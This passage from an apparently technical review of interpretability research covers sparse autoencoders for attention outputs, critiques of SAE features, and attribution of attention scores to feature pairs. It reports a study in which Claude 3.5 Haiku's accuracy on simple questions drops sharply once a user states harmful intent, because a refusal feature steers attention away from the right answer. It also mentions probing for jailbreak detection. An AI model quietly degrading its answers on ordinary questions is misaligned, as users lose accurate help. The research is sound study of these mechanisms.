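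The usual test for induction heads does not reveal this difference, because it uses a long sequence of random tokens repeated in full. Almost every position in the repeat has a long match behind it, so both heads score well. Researchers could have varied the match length without an SAE, and Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had already found long-prefix induction in both induction heads of a two-layer model. The SAE features gave researchers a reason to vary the match length when testing these two heads.

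### The positional signal and the word "and"

The indirect-object circuit was a harder test because researchers had already studied it head by head without working out what its positional signal encoded. The prompts are again sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...".

Kissane and colleagues replaced the output of attention layer 5 with its features plus the error term, then removed the features one at a time. Hundreds of features fired at the second "John" on at least one prompt, but only three lowered the average logit difference between the names by more than 0.2 when removed. Removing the error term had little effect by comparison. The three features all fire on repeated tokens, but differ in whether the token first appeared before or after "and". The researchers concluded that the signal depends only on the side of "and" where the repeated name first appeared.

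They also checked this by patching, again without the SAE. They replaced the outputs of attention layers 5 and 6 at the second "John" with outputs from altered sentences, then measured the logit difference, scaled so that zero-ablating those outputs gives 0% and leaving them unchanged gives 100%.

| Change to the sentence | Logit difference kept |
| --- | --- |
| New names, extra text at the start and extra text between the two "John"s, with the order around "and" unchanged | 93% |
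| "and" becomes "plus" | 68% |
| "and" becomes "with" | 47% |
| "and" becomes "alongside" | about 43% |
| "and" becomes a comma | 35% |
| "and" becomes "including" | 29% |

Changing almost everything in the original sentence gave 93%, while changing only "and" to "alongside" gave 43%. This contrast rules out the earlier guess that the signal is the distance between the two occurrences. It also counts against a general signal such as "this was the second name in the sentence", which should survive the change to "alongside".

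The signal does not depend entirely on "and". "Plus" preserves two thirds of the effect, and a related feature in layer 3 also responds to "or". The model may be detecting words that join two items in a list, with "and" as the most common case.

This odd signal may arise because an induction head attends to the token after the first occurrence of the name. For the name "John", that token is "and" if the sentence starts "When John and Mary" and "went" if it starts "When Mary and John". Someone looking only at the attention pattern would see ordinary induction in both cases and could easily miss that the head carries different information.

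### Good averages, poor reconstructions

The researchers could not trace the rest of the circuit in the same way. When they replaced each layer's attention output with its reconstruction, the model kept roughly its original preference for the right name at layers 1 to 6, but lost a noticeable part of it at layers 0, 7 and 8. The reconstructions of later layers raised the preference but changed the model's predictions in other ways, so the increase was a sign of damage.

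The layer 0 SAE had the best averages of any layer, with 99% of the loss recovered and 97% of sampled features interpretable, but it still dropped something this task requires. Good average scores over ordinary text therefore don't guarantee that an SAE preserves what a particular task needs. Anyone who uses an attention SAE to study a circuit should first check that the model can still do the task with the reconstruction in place. Kissane and colleagues suspect that the features missing from the late-layer SAEs concern specific names. There are many such features and each is rare, so an SAE has few chances to learn them.

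### Dead features

A dead feature never activates, so it wastes memory and computation. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, counted a feature as dead if it did not activate for 10 million tokens. They trained SAEs with 32,768 features on Llama 3.1 8B and found far more dead features in attention outputs than in the residual stream.

| Activation | Effective rank (out of 4,096) | Dead at L0 = 32 | Dead at L0 = 64 | Dead at L0 = 128 |
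| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attention output, layer 7 | 2,351 | 90.3% | 75.7% | 57.0% |
| Residual stream, layer 7 | 3,664 | 6.7% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Attention output, layer 15 | 2,506 | 79.9% | 54.7% | 25.6% |
| Residual stream, layer 15 | 3,611 | 45.7% | 8.0% | 0.1% |
| Attention output, layer 23 | 2,654 | 70.5% | 56.7% | 39.0% |
| Residual stream, layer 23 | 3,634 | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Their explanation is that attention outputs occupy only part of the space available to them. They measured this by effective rank. A singular value decomposition finds the independent directions in which a set of activations varies, and gives each a size σ_k. With p_k = σ_k / Σσ, the effective rank is

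exp(−Σ p_k ln p_k)

Four directions of equal size have an effective rank of 4. If one direction has a share of 0.97 and the other three have 0.01 each, the effective rank is 1.18. Attention outputs in Llama had an effective rank of about 60% of the full dimension, compared with roughly 90% for MLP outputs and the residual stream. In the middle layer, 39% of the dimensions were enough to recover 99% of the loss that zero ablation causes.

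An SAE usually starts with feature directions spread at random over the whole space. If the activations vary little along many of those directions, the corresponding features respond weakly at first. The SAEs in this study keep only the k strongest features at each position, so a feature that is never among them gets no training signal from the reconstruction error.

Wang, Ge and colleagues therefore projected the features' starting directions onto the 768 directions in which the activations vary most. For layer 15 at an L0 of 50, this reduced the number of dead features from about 16,100 of 32,768 to 4. An older method, which adds a loss term to train dead features, left about 55. With a million features, combining the new initialisation with an optimiser suited to rarely active features reduced the share of dead features from 87% to below 1%.

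Reconstruction improved much less. Reviving nearly half of the dictionary lowered the normalised error only from 0.334 to 0.317. In layer 7, the new method left 5,308 dead features and the older remedy left 98, yet the new method had the lower error. Dead features are wasteful, but most of an attention SAE's reconstruction error must have other causes, since it remains when nearly every feature is alive.

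Low rank cannot fully explain dead features. At an L0 of 32, SAEs trained on the residual stream have 45.7% dead features in layer 15 and 0.3% in layer 23, although the two layers have almost equal effective ranks. Wang, Ge and colleagues describe the link as a strong correlation whose cause is unresolved. Attention outputs also don't always have the lowest rank. In the middle layer of Qwen3-4B, their appendix gives an effective rank of 1,122 for the attention output and 990 for the residual stream.

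A second cause of dead features may be the average activation. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (Simon, Adams and Zou, 2026) reports that some coordinates have a mean that is large compared with how much they vary from token to token. This shifts each feature's initial response up or down, depending on how the feature lines up with the mean, and features that point against the mean tend to die. With identical settings, the paper reports almost no dead features in GPT-2 and over 70% in AlphaFold3, a model that predicts protein structures. Wang, Ge and colleagues subtract the mean before computing the effective rank, so their measure would miss this offset.

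It is also unclear how far the low-rank account applies to the SAEs of Kissane and colleagues. These SAEs work on z, before the output projection W_O, and the 2025 version of the rank study found that W_O compresses the heads' outputs further. The ICML 2026 version, *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, instead emphasises that different heads write into overlapping parts of the space. The two accounts are compatible, since W_O determines where each head writes.

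### Use in larger explanations

An interpretable feature may add little to an explanation of the model's behaviour. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic tried attention-output SAEs in *Progress on Attention* (2025). Like Kissane's group, they found broadly interpretable features, including ones for induction and for continuing sequences. They then added these features to attribution graphs built from transcoders, which lets the graphs show at which layer and position information moved. Without the attention features, an edge between two features combines every route through the attention heads of all the layers in between.

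They found this moderately useful, but less so than they had expected. The attention features often resembled transcoder features already in the graph, or were easy to guess from them. Their report is informal, describes preliminary work and gives no measurements to support this judgement, but they had built such graphs and wanted the features to help.

They also point out that an attention-output feature has no fixed assignment to heads. Its decoder slices are fixed, but the heads that activate it can differ between prompts. The feature is also visible only at the position that receives the information. Jermyn and colleagues generally prefer multi-token transcoders, which learn features at the source and a fixed mixture of heads to move them, though attention-output SAEs are easier to train because they need only one position at a time.

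Training on one layer at a time may be another limitation. In an 18-layer model, Jermyn and colleagues trained a single SAE on the value vectors of layers 4 and 10 together. It needed about half as many active features as two separate SAEs to reach the same error, which suggests that some of the information attention carries is spread across layers.

Like the feature circuits described earlier, DFA takes the attention weights as given. On a multiple-choice question, a feature at the last position may show that the model copied the letter B, and DFA can trace that feature to the second option. But DFA cannot explain why the model attended to that option rather than the others, which is the interesting part of the computation.

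## How well sparse features survive testing

Kissane and colleagues judged their attention SAEs mainly by how many features people could interpret and how much of the model's loss the reconstruction recovered. Most research on SAEs uses the same two measures, although language models now do most of the interpreting. Attention heat maps also looked reasonable until Jain and Wallace shuffled the attention weights and found that many predictions barely changed. Several groups have since tried similar controls on sparse features, mostly with dictionaries trained on the residual stream or on MLP layers.

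### Random models and random dictionaries

To score a feature automatically, a language model reads passages in which the feature is active and writes a description, and then a model tries to predict from that description where else the feature is active. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) asked whether these scores drop when the transformer has learned nothing. They trained SAEs on Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights of the same mean and variance. As a control, they also gave the trained models a new random vector for each occurrence of a token, so that the activations held no consistent information about the words.

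In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored near chance. The trained and random scores were further apart in the smallest models, and Bricken and colleagues had earlier found that such scores differed between a trained one-layer model and a random one.

SAEs may find clean features in a random transformer because its input is still real text. Suppose a token's vector is x = Dz, where z has few non-zero entries. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, which changes the directions but keeps the same sparse z. An SAE can therefore find a clean feature for a particular word even though the network has computed nothing useful.

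Heap and colleagues measured how many different tokens each feature responds to. In trained models, features in later layers responded to more tokens, while in random models they still responded to only one or a few. The trained models therefore had more abstract features, a difference the usual score did not detect. Heap and colleagues do not claim that SAEs find nothing beyond what a random model contains.

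In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained model and randomised the dictionary. They trained SAEs with 73,728 features on Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, while holding part of each SAE at or near its random starting values. To test causal editing, they transferred features from one word to another, for example from "Tokyo" to "Paris". After a good edit, the model places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there.

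| Dictionary | Variance explained (JumpReLU) | Causal editing (BatchTopK) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72–0.74 |
| Directions kept within cosine 0.8 of their random start | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Directions fixed at random | 0.58 | 0.57–0.62 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.60 | 0.63 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match trained SAEs, but on these two measures only the baseline in the second row does, and the fully random dictionaries did clearly worse. The directions in the second row are not very random, because a cosine of 0.8 leaves room for a learned component 0.6 times as long as the whole vector. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so training can change a feature a great deal within that limit.

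The result for probing is more damaging. When Korznikov and colleagues picked the single feature that best identified a concept such as positive sentiment, fixed random directions reached an accuracy of 0.70, the same as the trained SAE. With tens of thousands of features to choose from, some will fit a concept by chance. About 30% of the features with a random encoder also scored above 0.7 for interpretability. The researchers describe their findings as a critique of how people evaluate SAEs, not a verdict against SAEs.

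### What the reconstruction leaves out

An attention heat map shows the weights a head actually used, so only people's interpretation of it can be wrong. A feature dictionary is learned by a second network and may contain structure that the model never uses. But researchers can replace the model's activations with the dictionary's reconstruction of them and measure how much worse the model performs, a test that a heat map does not allow.

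The reconstruction error is still large. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained cross-layer transcoders on the 36-layer model Qwen3-8B. In these transcoders, a feature reads from one layer and can write to the outputs of all later MLP layers. With 360 active features per token, about ten per layer, their best version left 27% of the variance unexplained. A version with exactly ten active features in every layer left less than 4% unexplained in the last layer but more than 40% in layers 15 to 19.

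In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) examined what this error consists of. For SAEs on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, they fitted a matrix B that predicts the error from the original activation:

x − x̂ ≈ Bx

The fit explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the sparse autoencoder (SAE) error, depending on the SAE. It should have failed if the error were just noise, so the result suggests that SAEs miss whole regions of the activation space. A similar fit predicted 70–95% of the variation in the error's squared length, except in the first and last few layers. Larger SAEs also tended to fail on the same tokens as smaller ones.

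The part of the error that Bx cannot predict is more worrying. In the middle layers, it stayed about the same size as the dictionary grew with L0 held fixed, so a larger dictionary is unlikely to make error nodes disappear. When Engels and colleagues trained new SAEs on this remainder, they got poor reconstructions and less interpretable features. The remainder also raised the model's loss in proportion to its size. Adding a linear prediction from the SAEs of earlier components reduced it more than choosing the active features more carefully did.

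Gurnee reported in 2024 that SAE errors harm a model's predictions more than random changes of the same length do. This criticism now looks weaker because, according to Engels and colleagues, later studies found that the difference disappears if the random change points from one real activation towards another.

Unexplained variance is also an imperfect measure of how much a reconstruction changes the model's predictions. Shabalin and Piotrowski reconstructed the outputs of Gemma 3 4B's MLP layers from only the most active neurons, which was less accurate than predicting the average output. After they trained one linear map to correct the result, the model's predictions were closer to the original than with transcoders, even though much more variance remained unexplained. They trained the map partly on the model's predictions, which somewhat favours the neurons in this comparison. Still,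 the result suggests that some of what transcoders reconstruct has little effect on the model's predictions.

Good reconstruction does not guarantee the right features either. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations of 100 numbers each, combining about 20 of 3,200 known directions at a time, and gave each SAE the correct dictionary size and sparsity. When all directions were equally common, three of the four SAE types explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions. BatchTopK, for example, found only 3. The fourth type, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of features at each position, found 99.9%.

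With frequencies as uneven as those in real text, all four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the others 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most frequent. The artificial task may be harder than the real one, because 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions overlap much more than 73,728 do in 2,304. But TopK's success in the easier setting shows that the other SAEs could have found the directions but learned something else.

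### Different runs, different features

Training an SAE again from a different random start is enough to get an alternative set of features, whereas Jain and Wallace had to search for alternative attention weights that gave the same prediction. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs from different random starts on the same data in the same order. They paired their features one to one, and counted a pair as shared if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 both between the encoder vectors and between the decoder vectors.

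The two SAEs trained on Pythia-160M shared 42% of their 32,768 features, and the two trained on Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their 131,000. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of an SAE's features appeared in no other run. Many of these were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity with a score of 0.865 out of 1. A single run therefore misses many interpretable features that another would find.

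Defenders reply that some types of SAE are more stable than others, and that small dictionaries are more stable than large ones. In their position paper on feature consistency, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) report an average similarity of 0.80 between matched features for TopK SAEs, although an average that high can still include many poor matches. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports that SAEs with 15 features matched 93.3% of the time, but so few features can give only a coarse summary of what a model represents.

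The other reply is that the unstable features matter less. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs under a looser criterion that compares only decoder vectors, but most features reappeared either almost always or almost never. The unstable ones were active less than half as often as the stable ones and tended to respond to fragments of words or punctuation. Removing them also did much less damage to the reconstruction and the model's predictions than removing stable ones, even when four times as many were removed to allow for their lower activity.

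Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable features of different runs occupy much the same part of the space. For example, suppose activations fill a plane evenly and the SAE has three features for it. One run might place them at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another at 60, 180 and 300. Each feature would have a cosine of only 0.5 with its nearest counterpart in the other run, so none would count as shared, yet both sets describe the same plane. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that the low-rank attention outputs behind many dead features may be one source of such regions.

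This defends the dictionary as a whole well, but not the individual labels, which are what people read. Wiegreffe and Pinter's distinction between *an* explanation and *the* explanation also applies here. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, recommends that researchers report stability across seeds and present SAE features as one valid approximate decomposition, not as the model's true features.

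### Splitting and absorption

A larger SAE often splits a smaller one's feature into narrower features, such as "mathematics" into "algebra" and "geometry". This feature splitting does little harm as long as researchers can find all the pieces. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a worse problem, in which a general feature fails to activate on particular cases because a more specific feature activates instead.

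The sparsity penalty causes feature absorption. Suppose "starts with S" and "the word *short*" are two directions at right angles, each present at strength 1. An SAE with one feature for each must activate both, for a penalty of 2λ. If the "short" feature instead points halfway between the two directions, it can reconstruct the activation by itself at strength √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. Both solutions reconstruct the activation equally well, so training favours the one with the smaller penalty. The "starts with S" feature then stays off for "short" but works normally on other words.

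Chanin and colleagues found this case in Gemma-2-2B. One feature detected words beginning with S well but did not respond to "short". A separate feature for "short" pointed only slightly in the "starts with S" direction, but it was about five times as active as the general feature usually is, so it contributed about as much in that direction. Ablating this feature affected the model's ability to name the word's first letter far more than ablating any other. After they removed the "starts with S" component from the feature, ablating it had no significant effect.

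They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and changing the size or sparsity did not eliminate it. This limits what a feature graph can show, because a feature can be inactive even when the model represents the property. Absorption may be less of a problem in dictionaries for MLP layers. Paulo and Belrose found none in theirs, although they warn that the test may not suit MLP layers, and Shabalin and Piotrowski did not see it in their ordinarily trained transcoders.

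### Probing and steering

If SAEs separate a model's concepts cleanly, their features should help with practical tasks such as probing, which means training a simple classifier to detect a property from the model's activations. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), by Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, compared classifiers built on SAE features with ordinary methods on 113 yes-or-no tasks. The SAE classifiers did better on some datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods brought no consistent improvement. The researchers also used SAEs to find spurious correlations and badly labelled data, but got similar results with simpler methods.

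In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published negative results from using SAE features to detect harmful requests. They tested their classifiers on new jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. They expected a classifier that used only a few SAE features to generalise better than a linear probe on the full activations, because it would have fewer accidental patterns to rely on. It did worse, and the team gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority.

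Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, objected that this was a poor test of SAEs. He argued that even with a perfect dictionary, a classifier limited to a few features might not generalise much better than an ordinary probe. In his view, the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts, which is not fundamentally a claim about SAEs. He thinks SAEs are more useful when nobody has labelled data for the concept they want to remove. His group had used them this way on a classifier that guessed people's professions partly from their gender, removing the gender features without any gender labels. However, he acknowledged that deleting gendered words also works well on that task.

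A member of the DeepMind team answered that the team had based its decision on several failed applications and known faults such as absorption, not on one experiment. The gap also counted against SAEs, since an SAE with the right concepts should at least have come close to the probe. I think this answer is fair, although the experiment provides little evidence about whether SAEs can discover concepts that nobody thought to look for. Both sides ended up describing SAEs as something like a clustering method, useful for suggesting hypotheses.

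Steering, in which researchers set a feature to a high value to change what the model writes, has a similar history. *AxBench* (2025) found that SAEs steered worse than simple baselines and that prompting worked best. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that poor labels were part of the cause. They matched SAE features for Gemma 2 9B to users' tags on Stack Exchange posts, kept the 50 best matches, and chose a steering strength for each feature.

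With these changes, SAEs came close to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains few parameters, but still not to prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen point out that prompting has an advantage because the model was trained to follow instructions. Their own method also has an advantage, since it tests only concepts for which the SAE has a well-matched feature. The method also needs labelled data, which SAEs were supposed to make unnecessary.

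### Neurons in disguise

The simplest alternative to a learned dictionary for an MLP layer is the layer's own neurons. Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) tested both on SAEBench, a standard set of tests, in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*. The absorption score measures how often other features take over a simple concept, so lower is better.

| Unit | Probing accuracy, Gemma-2-2B | Probing accuracy, Llama 3.1 8B | Absorption, Gemma-2-2B |
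| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SAE features | 0.846 | 0.879 | 0.087 |
| Transcoder features | 0.854 | not tested | 0.025 |
| MLP neurons | 0.827 | 0.876 | 0.000 |
| Random transformer | 0.798 | 0.837 | 0.007 |

Neurons do almost as well as learned features on the probing test, but so does a transformer with random weights. Because the test barely distinguishes a trained model from an untrained one, it cannot show that neurons and features are equally good. Ye and colleagues also found that most transcoder features do not resemble any neuron, and suggested that transcoders may be producing features that the model does not have.

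Shabalin and Piotrowski studied the minority of transcoder features that resemble neurons. They call a feature a neuron feature if its encoder and decoder both closely match those of a single neuron. In the late layers of the Gemma 3 models, neuron features make up 6% to 37% of the dictionary, depending on model size, but 58% to 83% of all feature activations.

They are also the features that recur across different training runs. The table compares pairs of transcoders trained on one layer of Gemma 3 4B from different random starts.

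| Dictionary size | Features found in both runs | Of these, neuron features |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 7,600 |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 12,600 |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 10,500 |

Only about 22,000 features in a dictionary of a million are stable. The layer has 20,480 neurons, counting positive and negative activations separately, so the dictionary's extra size adds few features that appear in both runs.

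Shabalin and Piotrowski then compared how small changes to the input affect the outputs of the transcoder and the real MLP layer. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the whole transcoder scored about 0.3. The neuron features alone scored the same, while all the other features together scored only about 0.05. This supports Olah's concern that a transcoder may reproduce a layer's output by a different mechanism. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the contributions of the neuron features involved in addition cut the model's accuracy on sums from 94.3% to 30.6%.

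Some of the other features are still useful. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", it activates three neurons that also respond to unrelated things, while some transcoder features combine a few neurons into a cleaner signal for "red". JumpReLU transcoders also have many stable features that match no neuron, but Shabalin and Piotrowski did not investigate them. Their comparison covers only the effects of very small changes, so a feature that scores badly could still predict the result of a larger intervention.

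Attention-output SAEs have no equivalent baseline because an attention layer has no neurons for the dictionary to recover. The nearest natural unit is the head, but most heads perform several functions.

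## Explaining attention scores by pairs of features

Direct feature attribution takes the attention weights as given. To explain the scores behind those weights, Kamath and colleagues split the residual stream vectors at the reading position and the source position into sparse features. They then write each score as a sum over pairs of features, one from each position, and call this QK attribution.

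### Multiplying out the score

An SAE trained on the residual stream rewrites the vectors at reading position i and source position j as

x_i = Σ_a f_a d_a + b + ε_i

x_j = Σ_c g_c d_c + b + ε_j

Here f_a and g_c are the strengths of the features at the two positions, d_a and d_c are their directions, b is the SAE's constant and ε is the error. With W = W_Qᵀ W_K, the score is x_iᵀ W x_j / √d. This expression is bilinear, meaning that it is linear in each vector when the other is fixed, so it multiplies out like two brackets:

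√d · s_ij = Σ_a Σ_c f_a g_c (d_aᵀ W d_c) + Σ_a f_a (d_aᵀ W b) + Σ_c g_c (bᵀ W d_c) + bᵀ W b + (terms containing ε)

The sum is exact because it includes the errors. Each feature pair contributes the product of its two strengths multiplied by a weight, d_aᵀ W d_c / √d. The strengths depend on the text, while the weight depends only on the parameters of the model and the SAE. Researchers compute every term, sort the terms by size and read the feature labels of the largest. If 80 features are active at each position, each vector has 82 parts, counting the constant and the error, so the score has 82 × 82 = 6,724 terms.

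Many models also rescale the residual stream before each attention layer. Rescaling is not linear, so Kamath and colleagues replace it with a linear approximation fitted to the prompt.

The toy head from the Aunt Sally example has only two feature pairs with non-zero weights, and its constants and errors are zero.

| Query feature (strength) | Key feature (strength) | Pair weight | Adds to "Sally" | Adds to "Bob" |
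| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Current token is Aunt" (2) | "Previous token was Aunt" (2 at "Sally", 0 at "Bob") | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| "Name expected" (1) | "First name" (1 at both) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Total score | | | 4.5 | 0.5 |

The pairs of features explain why "Sally" gets an attention weight of 0.97, which a heat map could not do. If we delete the feature "previous token was Aunt" from the key at "Sally", the score for "Sally" falls to 0.5, the same as for "Bob". "Sally" and "Bob" then each get a weight of 0.38, and "park" gets 0.23.

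### Competition between positions

If the score for "Bob" rose to 4.5, the weight on "Sally" would fall to about 0.50, even though every term for "Sally" stayed the same. The terms for one position therefore cannot explain the attention pattern on their own.

Softmax depends only on differences between scores:

a_ij / a_im = exp(s_ij − s_im)

In the original example, "Sally" gets about 55 times the weight of "Bob" because their scores differ by 4, and that whole difference comes from the "Aunt" pair. The name pair adds 0.5 to both scores, so it cancels out between them and matters only in the comparison with "park".

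The same argument applies to some of the constant terms. Leaving normalisation aside, Σ_a f_a (d_aᵀ W b) and bᵀ W b are the same for every source position, so they can't affect where the head attends, however large they are. The term Σ_c g_c (bᵀ W d_c) varies between source positions, and it biases the head towards certain keys whatever the current word is. A list sorted by size mixes the terms that cancel with those that affect attention, so a reader who wants to know why the head attended to one position should compare the lists for several.

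### An aunt, an antonym and an exam question

Kamath and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 model, mostly on prompts where their earlier feature graphs had not explained the attention. For each prompt, they used head loadings to find the heads that carried the important influences between features, and listed the feature pairs that contributed to those heads' attention scores. Then they changed the strengths of some features to see whether the model's answer changed.

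On the Aunt Sally prompt, the heads that move "Sally" to the second "Aunt" attend to it both because it is a name and because it is the name of an aunt or uncle. In the 3–10% of heads with high loadings, the researchers reduced the "name of an aunt or uncle" features at "Sally", but only in the QK circuit, so the OV circuits could still copy everything they had copied before. Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts, so the features were affecting where the heads attended.

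They had to change so many heads partly because other heads compensate, much as the backup name movers do in GPT-2. When they froze the attention patterns of the remaining heads, they needed to change fewer than half as many.

Induction also requires earlier heads that record "Aunt" at the position of "Sally". In Haiku, the scores of these heads came mainly from "first name" features at the query and "title before a name" features at the key, which are active on words such as "Aunt" and "Mr.". The researchers did not test whether position matters too, but it presumably does, since a text may contain several titled names and the head should attend to the nearest one.

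A variant with "Aunt Mary Sue" shows why a single pair of features rarely explains the whole attention score. At the second "Mary", one contribution to the score comes from "Mary" at the query and "token after Mary" at the key. Another comes from "name of an aunt or uncle" features at both the query and the key. The cross terms, such as "Mary" with "name of an aunt or uncle", are weak, so the contributions form a matrix of rank at least 2. No single pair of a combined query property and a combined key property can reproduce that matrix.

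The French prompt *Le contraire de "petit" est* asks for the opposite of "small", and Haiku answers "grand". The earlier graph had edges from "small" features to "large" features, but did not show what turned one into the other. A limited set of heads carried those edges. When the researchers suppressed "opposite" features on the query side, Haiku became much less likely to answer "grand" and began to answer with words close to "petit", such as "peu" and "faible". Suppressing "adjective" features on the key side had a similar but smaller effect.

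*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (Draye, Lei and colleagues, 2025) studied the English version in GPT-2 after further training that penalised every attention link between positions. The retrained model used only 0.22% of its possible links, with a loss target of 3.50, compared with 3.48 for the original. In the retrained model, five heads accounted for 80% of the influence of the "large" features on the output "small", whereas the original needed more than forty.

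The results of Draye and colleagues only partly match those of the Haiku study, although they say the two agree. In the retrained GPT-2, the "opposite" features acted through the keys, and the queries depended mainly on features for bracketed tokens. In Haiku, by contrast, suppressing "opposite" features at the query changed the answer. The retrained GPT-2 may also solve the task differently from the original, since the penalty encouraged it to reorganise its attention.

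The multiple-choice prompt is a question about the year World War II ended, with options A (1776), B (1945) and C (1865). Haiku chooses B. The heads that carry this answer have high scores where a "correct answer" feature is active at the key. Part of the score comes from pairing this feature with query features that represent having to answer a multiple-choice question, and part comes from pairing it with the constant on the query side. These heads therefore tend to attend to correct answers in any context, and more strongly when the model has to answer a multiple-choice question.

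To test this, Kamath and colleagues weakened the "correct answer" feature on the tokens of option B, and in further runs also strengthened it on option A or C. They report that these experiments validated the mechanism. It is harder to explain how the model marks 1945 as correct. In the graph, "1945" features appear to combine with "end of World War II" features from the question, but error nodes hide most of what arrives from other positions.

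### Are "correct answer" features enough?

A feature can mark an option as correct only if the model has seen the question before it processes the option, because tokens cannot attend to later tokens. The post *Correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice* tests Llama 3 models with the question placed after the options, so the options' tokens cannot carry such a feature. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct still answered 91.8% of the questions in a school science set correctly, compared with 98.6% when the question came first.

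The post then ranks heads by their direct effect on the correct answer and keeps those that make up 80% of the total. The lists for the two prompt orders were nearly identical, both in this model and in two smaller models on simpler tasks. The author concludes that "correct answer" features cannot be the main mechanism.

The argument shows that the models need some other mechanism when the question comes last. The evidence is weaker for ordinary prompts, because one head can respond to different feature pairs on different texts, and a list of heads would not reveal the change. The author acknowledges this possibility. Running QK attribution on both prompt orders would test it directly. The Haiku interventions were also on a different model, so both results could be right.

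### Yellow bananas and red ones

Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether the color of a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Kamath and colleagues expected the model to work out the color of a banana and compare it with the color in the prompt, but they found no clear evidence of this.

Features at "banana" feed into the judgement in both versions. These features do not differ in a way that would explain the opposite answers, but the heads that carry them do differ. What the researchers call concordance heads attend from the colour to "banana" when the two fit, and their output contributes to a feature for plausible properties. Discordance heads attend when the colour and "banana" do not fit, and their output contributes to a feature for discordant statements.

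QK attribution explains the difference. "Yellow" at the query and "banana" at the key raise the scores of the concordance heads and lower those of the discordance heads. Replacing "yellow" with "red" reverses both effects. A graph with fixed attention patterns would miss this step because the comparison happens in the attention scores.

The researchers then kept the word "yellow" in the prompt but weakened a "yellow" feature and strengthened a "red" one in the queries of these heads. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed to "No". Scaling the output of even one such head flipped the answer. Changing "No" to "Yes" took larger interventions. Kamath and colleagues suggest that several concordance heads may each check a different aspect of a statement, while one clear mismatch is enough to reject it.

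The same heads also distinguish 18 + 5 = 23 from 18 + 6 = 23. At "23", the query contains a feature for numbers separated by an interval of 5, which raises the concordance heads' score for "5" and lowers it for "6". Again, the researchers found no clear evidence that the model first computed the sum. The arithmetic example makes the banana result more convincing, although the researchers do not know how many kinds of statement the heads can check.

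### Finding what lowers a score

In the color example, the researchers could find the negative contributions because they already had two contrasting prompts. A head may attend to one position because something lowered the scores of the others. QK attribution gives the negative terms at every position, but Kamath and colleagues have no automatic way to pick out the important ones, so someone has to look for them by hand.

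Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes a case where such a search succeeded. Haiku correctly answered all 129 two-option questions the researchers gave it. When they added a statement that the user intended to do harm with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%. The "correct answer" feature was still more active on the right option than on the wrong one in about 93% of cases, but the heads that normally select the answer no longer reliably attended to the right option.

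In these heads, a feature associated with refusing a request and offering an alternative had strong negative interactions with key-side features for harmful content. Its interaction with the "correct answer" feature, the more obvious candidate, was negligible. For comparison, the researchers calculated the interactions of 1,000 random feature pairs in a typical answer-selection head. The interaction of the refusal and harm pair was 3.4 standard deviations below their mean.

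Weakening the refusal feature restored accuracy to 93%, and so did weakening it only in the queries of some middle-layer heads. This is stronger evidence than the single-prompt case studies because it covers a whole set of questions and locates the effect in the attention scores.

The key side is less well understood. A negative contribution equal for both options would cancel in the softmax, so the harm features must have lowered the right option's score more than the wrong one's. Consistent with this, strengthening a harm feature on the wrong option raised accuracy to 81%. But weakening that feature on the right option did not reliably help. Anthropic's researchers suggest that information about harm may be spread over many features and layers. They also found that the error terms interacted with the refusal feature in ways they had not worked out.

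### Position, errors and thousands of pairs

The derivation above assumes that W is the same for every pair of positions. With rotary position embeddings it is not. These embeddings divide each query and key into pieces of two numbers and rotate each piece by an angle that depends on its position. *HiSA* (2026) writes the resulting score as an exact sum over these pieces. In the notation used here,

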